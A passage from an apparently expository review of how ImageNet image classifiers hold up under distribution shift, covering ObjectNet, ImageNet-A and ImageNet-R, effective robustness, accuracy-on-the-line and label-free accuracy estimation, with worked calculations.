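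A steady gap is less discouraging than it sounds, because it is roughly what a straight line on the log-odds scale would produce at these accuracies. If the shift lowered every network's log-odds by 1.8, networks with 60%, 71% and 80% standard accuracy would get 20%, 29% and 40% on the shifted set, with gaps of 40, 42 and 40 points. The best network would score twice as high as the worst on the shifted set, with almost the same gap. Six networks are too few to establish such a line for ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues later fitted trends to 204 models.

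The effect of each control is harder to estimate. Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings of each control from best to worst within each class, then averaged over the classes. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. They expected nearly equal scores if a control made no difference, but ranking would produce a gap even then, because scores vary by chance. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 for each of the four rooms. If the true accuracy were 29% for every setting, chance would still put the best room about 15 points above the worst on average, and the best of three viewpoints about 10 points above the worst. These estimates are a little high, because scores vary less in classes that are very easy or very hard for the network. Still, chance could account for much of the reported effect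 of background and viewpoint. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't have this problem, because it involves no ranking.

Another experiment suggests that the look of phone pictures doesn't fully explain the problem. The team made an exception to its own ban on training with ObjectNet and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on the photographs. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. If the photographs shared some simple peculiarity, such as the colours of phone cameras, a few examples should have been enough to correct for much of it. But only the last layer was retrained, so a network trained on such pictures from the start might do much better.

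In a preliminary test, seven people were asked to name the objects present in the scene, and they reached about 95%. This task is more forgiving than a network's, which allows only a single guess. They consistently failed on a few images with unusual specimens or viewpoints that hid the object's shape.

### Cropping to the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the networks had faced an unfair task. Most ImageNet photographs show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often show several. A network that answers "desk" when the label is "mug" may have correctly recognised something in the picture. Top-5 accuracy only partly solves this problem, because all five guesses can name things in the picture other than the labelled one.

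To test this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave six networks, including VGG-19, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3, only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs. When Borji ran whole photographs through his own software, the scores were lower than the published ones, and compared with those lower scores, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

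Recovering 10 to 15 points of the 40 to 45-point loss still left a drop of 25 to 35 points. Borji thinks cropping might add 25 points to the original scores, but that would still leave a drop of 15 to 20 points.

The gain from cropping could also have more than one cause. Cropping out the desk removes a competing answer, but enlarging the mug to fill the network's input also provides more detail. Cropping ImageNet photographs in the same way would probably raise accuracy there too, so the remaining gap might be larger if both sets were cropped. In ordinary use, there is also usually no person to draw a box around the object before the classifier runs.

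Borji also judged many ObjectNet photographs to be hard for people, and found that people and networks tend to struggle with the same ones. Borji calls this look at extreme cases somewhat anecdotal, and the 95% estimate from seven annotators was also preliminary. Human accuracy on ObjectNet is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be far below 95% for hard photographs to explain ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%.

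### Rendered objects in strange poses

Photographs can't fully isolate the effect of rotation, because a chair on its side also casts different shadows and may need someone to hold it. Computer graphics can keep everything else fixed. Alcorn and colleagues did this in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), searching for poses of familiar objects that a network would misclassify.

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a 3D model of an object. Let R(p) be the picture of the object in pose p, where p holds its rotation angles and position, and let f be the network's score for the correct class. The search tries to make f(R(p)) as low as possible. One could simply try many random poses. With a differentiable renderer, which also calculates how each pixel changes when the object turns slightly, the search can instead follow the slope:

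p ← p − η · ∂f(R(p))/∂p

Here η is the size of each step. Every step turns or moves the object a little in the direction that lowers the correct class's score fastest. Calculating that direction requires the network's weights, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, classifies the method as a white-box attack. The earlier attacks on pixel values had to keep the change small, but this one can turn the object by any amount.

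Alcorn and colleagues concluded that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. The textbook places their method on the border between adversarial attacks and distribution shift. A camera might really see a lorry lying on its roof, but the search selects that pose because the network fails on it. A successful search therefore proves that failures exist but doesn't show how common they are on the road. ObjectNet's random rotations give better evidence of how often networks fail, although objects at home don't lie at random angles.

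Two checks make an experiment with rendered objects in strange poses fairer. The network should first recognise the same 3D model in an ordinary pose, because rendered objects can look slightly artificial. People should also judge the strange poses, because some views contain too little information for anyone to recognise the object, such as a baseball bat seen end-on, which looks like a disc.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

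ObjectNet used pictures that were unusual in ways chosen in advance. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues started instead from a network's mistakes. They wanted to remove photographs that a network can get right with a simple shortcut, such as answering "cow" whenever it detects a green pasture.

They first chose 200 ImageNet classes for which mistakes would be glaring, like confusing a Persian cat with a candle rather than a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded photographs with matching user labels from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 photographs. Finally, they selected by hand clear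 pictures that showed only one of the classes.

The team downloaded 81,413 photographs for the dragonfly class. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in total.

After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed recurring mistakes. Networks often labelled an object as something that usually accompanies it, such as a hummingbird feeder as "hummingbird" or snow as "shovel". They also applied categories too broadly, labelling tricycles as bicycles and digital clocks as keyboards. Predictions for one swimming alligator changed erratically between frames, and other pictures of it produced the labels "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

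Ordinary networks usually get at least 90% on standard photographs of these 200 classes. A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch got 2.17% on ImageNet-A, and DenseNet-121 got about 2%. The graduate students who built the set estimated that people would get about 90%.

The new ResNet-50 wasn't used in the filtering, yet it got almost none of the photographs right. If the original copies had failed mostly by chance, the new one should have got many right. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, did no better, so these failures aren't specific to one set of weights or one architecture.

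### Why scores bend at ResNet-50

On most natural test sets, accuracy rises fairly steadily with standard accuracy. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in this trend at about ResNet-50's level. Less accurate networks score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above the bend, each further point of standard accuracy comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

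VGG-16 is below the bend, ResNet-50 is at it, Inception-v3 is slightly above it and NASNet is well above it. On ImageNet-A, the step from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 therefore looks like no progress, and the later steps look much larger, although the first step gained 4.5 points on the new photographs of ImageNetV2.

Filtering can produce this pattern without any sudden improvement in the networks. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a filter keeps only the 100 it gets wrong. A weaker network that gets 880 right, all among ResNet-50's 900, scores zero on the filtered set. So would a network that got only 850 of those 900 right. A stronger network gets the same 900 right plus 10 more. Its accuracy on all 1,000 photographs is only one percentage point higher than ResNet-50's, but it scores 10% on the filtered set.

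More generally, let r be ResNet-50's accuracy on the pool, A the other network's accuracy, and B the share of photographs that both get right. The other network's accuracy on the filtered set is

(A − B) / (1 − r)

If the other network correctly classifies every photograph that ResNet-50 does, B equals r, and each extra point of A adds 1/(1 − r) points on the filtered set. With r = 90%, that is 10 points, about the same as the real slope. The match is only rough, because the pool for ImageNet-A came from other websites and the filter also removed near misses. But the steepness depends mainly on how many photographs the filter discards. If the team had filtered with NASNet, the bend should have appeared near NASNet's accuracy.

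The formula also shows that the filter favours networks that differ from ResNet-50. Suppose two networks both get 90% on the pool, as ResNet-50 does. If one shares 89.8 points of its correct answers with ResNet-50, it scores 2% on the filtered set, while one that shares 86 points scores 40%. The two are equally accurate on the whole pool, so ImageNet-A scores can't rank such networks fairly. A high score still reflects a real ability to recognise photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, but the rate of 8 points per point doesn't carry over to other hard photographs.

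Bigger networks did better on ImageNet-A, with ResNet-152 reaching 6.1%. Replacing ResNet-50's blocks with Res2Net blocks, which combine features at several scales, raised its accuracy to 14.6%, and the same change brought ResNet-152 to 22.4%. DeiT-small, a vision transformer (a network without convolutions), reached 19.0%. Its design may not account for all of that accuracy, because its training included Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and had raised an ordinary ResNet-50 to 6.6%.

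Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, but its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The photographs have little in common except that the filter kept them, so learning from some didn't help with the others.

### Drawings, sculptures and toys

The 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R include cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and toys. Its makers meant it to put more weight on shape than on texture. A tattoo of a dog, for example, has a dog's outline but the texture of skin. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, by the maintainers of timm, a large public collection of trained networks, compares scores on ImageNet-R with standard accuracy on the same 200 classes. It compares scores on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes, with accuracy on the full validation set.

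*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes experiments with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, both of which Basart helped to build. Several changes to a network had quite different effects on the two sets. The ImageNet-A scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who got 2.2% with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Effect on robustness to renditions |
|---|---|---|
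| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.1% | helps |
| Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.2% | hurts |
| First training on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% | mixed |
| Training on repainted images | 2.3% | helps |
| AugMix | 3.8% | helps |

Squeeze-and-Excitation lets a network strengthen or weaken whole channels according to the content of the entire image. ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many photographs as the usual training set, in about 21,000 classes. AugMix blends several altered versions of each training image.

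Training on repainted images helped with renditions but added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. That fits the texture explanation, since relying less on textures such as fur should help a classifier recognize a charcoal drawing of a cat but not help it with a misleading background. Training on more pictures helped much more on ImageNet-A than on renditions, perhaps because most of the extra pictures were photographs, like those in ImageNet-A.

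Squeeze-and-Excitation is the clearest example of a feature that helped on some images and hurt on others. A network with this feature won the last ImageNet competition in 2017, and the feature nearly tripled ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A, but it made networks less robust to renditions. Larger residual networks did better on both ImageNet-A and renditions.

The largest improvement on ImageNet-R came from combining AugMix with DeepAugment, a method that uses other neural networks to distort the training images. Together they lowered the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Basart still saw much room for improvement.

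Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked at what happens inside Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. For each connection in a layer, they recorded the share of a class's images for which it made a significant contribution. If that share is p for one class and q for another, the connection separates the classes by

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

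A connection that matters for 90% of dog images and 10% of teapot images contributes 1.76 to the separation between the two classes, while one with shares of 60% and 40% contributes 0.08. Average separation between classes fell from 0.365 on ordinary ImageNet images to 0.064 on ImageNet-R for Inception-v3, and from 0.227 to 0.078 for ResNet-50. So the paths that different classes take through the network are more alike for renditions than for photographs. These numbers don't show which network recognises more renditions, because separation doesn't measure accuracy. Separation also changed for an untrained Inception-v3, from 0.008 to 0.026, so part of any difference between the two sets doesn't come from what the network learned.

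### The highest scores

Much larger models have since classified most of ImageNet-A correctly. The top two entries on both the *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-A* leaderboard and OpenCodePapers' *Domain Generalization on ImageNet Sketch* date from March 2022, so their scores are better read as a minimum for what is possible in 2026 than as current records. Both entries are "model soups", which average the weights of several trained copies of a model.

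| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L, model soup | 94.2% | 77.2% |
| ViT-G/14, model soup | 92.7% | 74.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, further trained with CAR-FT | 81.5% | 65.5% |

These models learned from far more images than ImageNet's training set contains. The best score on ImageNet-A is slightly above the rough 90% estimate for people. All three models score 16 to 18 points lower on the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-A's photographs, which were selected for their difficulty. Part of that difference comes from the number of classes. On ImageNet-A, a model chooses between 200 classes that were picked because they are hard to confuse, while on ImageNet-Sketch it has to distinguish all 120 dog breeds using only drawings.

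## Separating robustness from accuracy, 2020–2021

By 2020, researchers often called a network robust because it scored higher than older ones on unusual images. Taori and colleagues objected that such a network may just be better at recognising objects in general. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. Ranking them by accuracy on the unusual images puts the second model first, even though it loses more accuracy. They therefore measured each network against the trend among ordinary networks.

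### Effective and relative robustness

Let acc₁(f) be a network's accuracy on the standard images, acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted ones, and β(x) the baseline, the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts at standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To find β, Taori and colleagues used only standard models, those trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no measure aimed at robustness. If the special models also helped to set the baseline, they would partly be competing with themselves. The team converted both accuracies of each standard model to log-odds and fitted a straight line. With L(p) for the log-odds of p, the line is

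L(β(x)) = m·L(x) + k

and reversing the conversion gives β(x) as a percentage. For ImageNetV2, the published values of ρ for the four networks of the running example imply that m is about 0.90 and k about −0.46. A network with 80% standard accuracy has log-odds of 1.39, so its expected log-odds on the new photographs are 0.90 × 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.79, or 68.7%. If it actually scored 70%, its effective robustness would be 1.3 points.

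A network can beat this baseline and still be useless, as Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). If the network with 80% standard accuracy and 68.7% on the new photographs replaced half of its answers, chosen at random, with random class names, its accuracies would drop to about 40% and 34.4%. An ordinary network with 40% standard accuracy should get 30.5% on the new photographs, so the altered network has almost 4 points of effective robustness, more than any real model in the study achieved on ImageNetV2.

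Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is a version of network f with some robustness measure added, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

For the sabotaged network, τ is about −34 points. A useful measure should make both ρ and τ positive.

ρ and τ often lead to different conclusions about adversarially trained networks. One of the test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, consists of video frames, each with up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people. In the stricter version of the test, a network must classify the main frame and all of its neighbours correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on this test, so they lost much less accuracy than expected from their scores on single frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average τ of −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate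 on this test, even though it lost more accuracy.

### Testing 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained models under 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions in total. They list 78 standard models, 86 that use a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data (these counts add up to 194, not 204). The conditions include seven natural shifts, the 38 corruption settings, a repainted version of the validation set and four adversarial attacks.

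Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on several natural shifts very well. The measure of fit, r², is the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for. It rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and was 0.95 on both ObjectNet and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Barbu and colleagues' six networks were too few to show whether ObjectNet scores follow a line, but this larger comparison shows that they do. On YTBB-Robust, a second set of video frames, r² was only 0.83, which Taori and colleagues attribute mainly to categories that don't match ImageNet's well.

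On ImageNetV2, effective robustness is −0.33 points for VGG-16, −0.77 for ResNet-50, +0.29 for Inception-v3 and +0.48 for NASNet. From VGG-16 to NASNet, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 13.4 points, while effective robustness rose by 0.8. The trend accounts for about 12.6 of the 13.4 points, so any ordinary network with the same improvement on the validation set would have gained about as much.

Even the remaining 0.8 points are doubtful. With 10,000 photographs, chance alone can move a score by nearly a point. Four of the collection's ordinary ResNet-50s, which come from different training runs, have ρ values of −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. That is a range of 1.1 points with no change in architecture, almost as much as the 1.25 points between the lowest and highest of the four networks being compared. This evidence is too weak to credit NASNet's cell design with a half-point of robustness.

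Deliberate attempts to improve robustness did little better on ImageNetV2. Every model that beat the trend by more than a point without extra training data had a standard accuracy below 70%. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on motion-blurred pictures had a ρ of 1.5, but its standard accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. By the trend line, its accuracy on the new photographs would be about 56%, about 7 points lower than the ordinary version's. The main exceptions among accurate networks had been trained on far more images, and they gained at most about 2 points.

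Training on less data did not change effective robustness either. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on between 1/2 and 1/32 of the usual images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed, but the networks stayed on the line. The researchers caution that this result may not extend to datasets larger than ImageNet or to other kinds of data.

### The four networks on the log-odds scale

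The four networks' accuracy gaps on new photographs and on corrupted images both shrink in percentage points, but the two trends differ when the gaps are calculated in log-odds.

| Network | Log-odds gap on ImageNetV2 | Log-odds gap on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 1.23 |
| NASNet-A Large | 0.60 | 1.07 |

On ImageNetV2, the gap in log-odds hardly changes, as on the probit scale, so the gap in percentage points shrinks only because of the scale. A gap of 0.6 means that the number of right answers per wrong one falls by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. That number falls from about 2.5 to 1.4 for VGG-16 and from 4.7 to 2.6 for NASNet.

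The fitted line predicts that the gap should widen a little. Its slope m is 0.90, so each unit of log-odds gained on the validation set corresponds to a gain of only 0.90 on the new photographs. An ordinary network with VGG-16's accuracy should have a gap of about 0.56, and one with NASNet's accuracy about 0.62. NASNet's gap of 0.60 is slightly below that, which is why its ρ is positive. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.11 with plain percentages. The two slopes are compatible because a percentage point near the top of the scale corresponds to more log-odds, so the same scores can give a slope above 1 on one scale and below 1 on the other.

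The log-odds gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted images narrowed from VGG-16 to NASNet. Corruption divides VGG-16's ratio of right to wrong answers by 5.5, and NASNet's by only 2.9. If NASNet had kept VGG-16's gap, it would have scored about 46% on corrupted images instead of 61.7%. The narrowing therefore accounts for roughly half of NASNet's 30-point gain over VGG-16 on these images.

This narrowing partly reflects VGG-16's unusual weakness on corruptions. AlexNet's log-odds gap is 1.55, ResNet-18's is 1.46 and GoogLeNet's is 1.29. With AlexNet as the baseline, NASNet's expected score would be about 50%, and its actual score is almost 12 points higher.

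Higher standard accuracy does not automatically narrow the gap either. SENet-154, a large network with Squeeze-and-Excitation, gets 81.3% on the validation set and 54.1% on corrupted images, a log-odds gap of 1.31. EfficientNet-B4, a later network with nearly the same standard accuracy as NASNet, has a gap of 1.24. Both gaps are wider than Inception-v3's, although Inception-v3 is less accurate on ordinary images. Some property of NASNet other than its standard accuracy must have helped narrow its gap.

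Whether the gain carried over depends on the kind of unusual image. For new photographs of the ImageNet type, it carried over almost exactly as expected, and once a network's validation score is known, knowing which of the four networks it is adds very little. For corrupted images, the later networks gained more than a uniform shift would predict, and the validation score can't replace a test on those images.

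### Whether corruption scores predict anything else

Corrupted images are much easier to get than new photographs, so it would be convenient if a network that resists noise and blur also did better than expected on new photographs.

Taori and colleagues checked this by calculating each model's effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 and correlating the two. They left out the standard models, including the four in the running example, whose ρ is close to zero by construction. The correlation was r = 0.24, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. Corruption robustness therefore accounts for about 6% (r²) of the variation on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

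Different versions of ResNet-50 show how weakly accuracy and robustness are related. One version in the table was trained on images with noise, motion blur, low contrast and JPEG compression, four of the corruptions in the test.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| With four corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.1 |
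| With AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |

The last version is almost 17 points more accurate than the ordinary one on corrupted images. On ImageNetV2 its effective robustness is only 0.7 points higher, which is within the range of the ordinary ResNet-50s.

Corruption robustness was more closely related to robustness under some other natural shifts. The correlation was about zero on ObjectNet, but 0.61 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 on those from YTBB-Robust, perhaps partly because video frames are often blurred or compressed. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the correlation was 0.35 across all the non-standard models and 0.76 among those using a robustness technique other than adversarial training. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix beat the trend on ImageNet-R by 11.2 points but showed no comparable gain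 on ImageNetV2. The claim that synthetic robustness doesn't transfer to natural shifts therefore fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet well, but is too broad as a general summary.

Some single corruptions also predict robustness better than the average of all of them. Robustness to changes in brightness, the best predictor, had a correlation as high as 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered brightness had a ρ of −0.28, so this training did not produce the predicted robustness. The two kinds of robustness probably share some other cause.

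### Accuracy on the line

These straight lines all came from ImageNet or similar datasets. Miller and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds more generally, with over 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. They used the probit scale, though log-odds would have worked about as well.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fit (R²) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
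| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, small versions of ImageNet pictures | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | The same with new light and textures | 0.975 | 39 |

The rendered objects are a different kind of task, in which a model estimates an object's pose instead of naming it.

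The CIFAR-10 models include methods much older than deep networks, such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures. They were far less accurate but followed the same line. Longer training, more training images and different settings only moved a model along the line. Miller and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not affect the gap beyond what accuracy predicts, but better pretraining data sometimes can. This agrees with the four networks' results on ImageNetV2.

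It also goes further than older theory could. Earlier results typically have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the two sources of pictures and d is some distance between them. This limits how far the two accuracies can differ. When the distance is large, the bound permits almost anything within those limits, including equally accurate models with very different shifted scores. A tight line well below the diagonal is a surprise from that point of view.

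The line doesn't appear in every dataset. One exception is Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals and tests whether models can detect tumours. Models that got 95% right on the hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread, and stronger augmentation reduced but did not eliminate it.

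Photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras are another exception. At new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (R² = 0.88), while those trained from scratch were more scattered around another (R² = 0.54). Miller and colleagues suspect that pretraining on ImageNet makes a network robust to more viewpoints than the animal cameras offer. Pretraining did not change the line for satellite pictures, which are all taken from directly overhead.

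The third exception is random noise on CIFAR-10, which gave an R² of only 0.44. Scores on corrupted images followed straight lines more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues did not explain why. But their theory suggests why models that are equally accurate on clean pictures can differ in accuracy on noisy ones.

### Why a line might appear, and how noise can break it

The theory reduces the problem to two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each picture is a list of d numbers x, drawn from a bell curve with mean yμ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total as its answer. The total has mean yθ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so its sign is right with probability

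acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

The shift changes μ to aμ + bΔ and σ to cσ. Here a weakens or strengthens the signal, c changes the spread, and Δ is a random direction of length 1. The same formula then gives, on the probit scale,

Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (a/c)·Φ⁻¹(acc) + (b/(cσ))·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the classifier only through how well its weights line up with Δ. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, and θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. With the 100,000 dimensions in the team's simulation, that is about 0.003, so the second term nearly disappears and all the classifiers fall close to one line. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy would drop to about 82%.

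Miller and colleagues' model is quite different from the skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, but both produce a straight line on the probit scale, so we can't use the line to determine which explanation is right, if either is. Miller and colleagues present their model only as a starting point. Its line must pass through the point where both accuracies are 50%, whereas the real line for ImageNetV2 is clearly offset downward.

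The argument also implies that classifiers may depart from the line in some cases. If someone chooses Δ after looking at the classifiers, as an adversarial attacker does, it need not be at right angles to their weights. A model trained on extra data that contains information about Δ can rise above the line. And if the spread isn't the same in every direction, adding equal noise in all directions affects classifiers differently.

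Two simple classifiers illustrate the last case. Classifier A relies on a feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and B relies on one with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2. Both are right Φ(1) = 84% of the time. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each feature, the variances add, so A's accuracy falls to Φ(2/√5), or 81%, and B's falls to Φ(0.2/√1.04), or 58%. B loses more because its feature is small relative to the noise. If the noise were instead proportional to each feature's standard deviation, both classifiers would lose the same amount of accuracy.

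On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues shaped the noise so that its variation matched that of the pictures, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The same mechanism might explain why the log-odds gap differs so much between networks on corrupted ImageNet pictures but so little on new photographs. VGG-16 could depend more than NASNet on faint details that noise and blur wipe out, but nobody in these studies tested that directly on the four networks.

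When the linear relation breaks down, accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicts accuracy on the shifted ones. The relation can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trace such a reversal to noisy data combined with irrelevant features in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

Drawing the line for a new kind of picture normally requires labels for those pictures, which could be used to measure accuracy directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoided the need for labels by measuring agreement, the share of pictures for which two networks give the same first guess, whether or not it is right.

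Where networks' accuracies on the shifted pictures followed a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the standard ones, agreement between many pairs of networks did too. The two lines had nearly the same slope and offset on the probit scale.

| Shifted test set | Accuracy: slope, offset, R² | Agreement: slope, offset, R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309, 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274, 0.993 |
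| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287, 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226, 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163, 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121, 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075, 0.226 |

The accuracy line for ImageNetV2 comes from 50 networks in the timm collection. It predicts 59.1% for VGG-16 and 71.7% for NASNet. Both figures match the baseline of Taori and colleagues to a tenth of a point, so the trend doesn't depend much on which ordinary networks are included.

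To estimate accuracy without labels, one first checks that the agreements lie on a line, then uses its slope and offset in place of the unknown slope and offset of the accuracy line. With the figures in the table, this gives 61.1% for VGG-16, 66.1% for ResNet-50, 67.5% for Inception-v3 and 73.7% for NASNet. These estimates are 1.5 to 2.8 points too high, compared with 10 to 13 points for the validation scores. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points for their method on test sets where the agreements follow a line.

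It isn't obvious why the agreement line should match the accuracy line, since two networks can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Yet the slope and offset matched for pairs with different architectures, and even for pairs of bad networks. Other methods, such as random forests, often gave straight lines of agreement too, but their slope or offset differed from the accuracy line's. The match therefore seems to depend on something particular to neural networks, and it isn't reliable for other kinds of classifier.

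In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 test sets. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. For ImageNet they used 109 public networks. The agreement method did well on most test sets, and two others did well on some. One counts the pictures on which a network's confidence exceeds a threshold learned from labelled validation pictures, and the other checks whether the network's answer stays the same when a picture is slightly altered.

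| Test set | Agreement | Confidence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.845 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest severity | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.790 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.838 | 0.961 | 0.846 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.654 | −0.095 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.818 |

The near-perfect score on ImageNetV2 is less impressive than it looks, because standard accuracy alone puts ordinary networks in nearly the right order there and a method can add little. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a method that overestimated every network's accuracy by 20 points could still score 1.

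Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but their own ImageNet results show a less clear division. Averaged over the ten methods, the correlation is 0.62 on ObjectNet, a natural shift, and 0.58 on ImageNet-C, a set of synthetic corruptions. The agreement method fails on ImageNet-A because adversarial filtering bends the trend at ResNet-50's accuracy, so a single straight line can't describe it.

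On Camelyon17's tissue images, the agreement method's rank correlation is −0.64, so choosing a model for a new hospital this way would tend to yield one of the worse ones. Baek and colleagues' preliminary check would have given a warning, since the agreements on those images don't follow a line either.

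## Where higher accuracy does not carry over, 2020–2025

Miller and colleagues had already found datasets, such as the tissue images of Camelyon17, where accuracy on familiar pictures predicts little about accuracy on new ones. Other researchers then looked for more such failures and their causes. They found networks that are equally accurate on familiar pictures but differ on unusual ones, networks that do worse on new pictures because of what helped them on familiar ones, and practical tasks on which progress stopped years ago.

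### One network, fifty random seeds

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a much larger residual network first trained on a far bigger image collection than ImageNet. All 30 shared that first stage and differed only in their further training on ImageNet.

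The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at the highest severity in ImageNet-C.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
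| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50s should be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, but only half a point apart on the validation set. The choice of test images can't explain the 11-point gap, because with 50,000 images it would shift a score by only about 0.2 points. A model's validation score also did not reliably predict its score on a given corruption.

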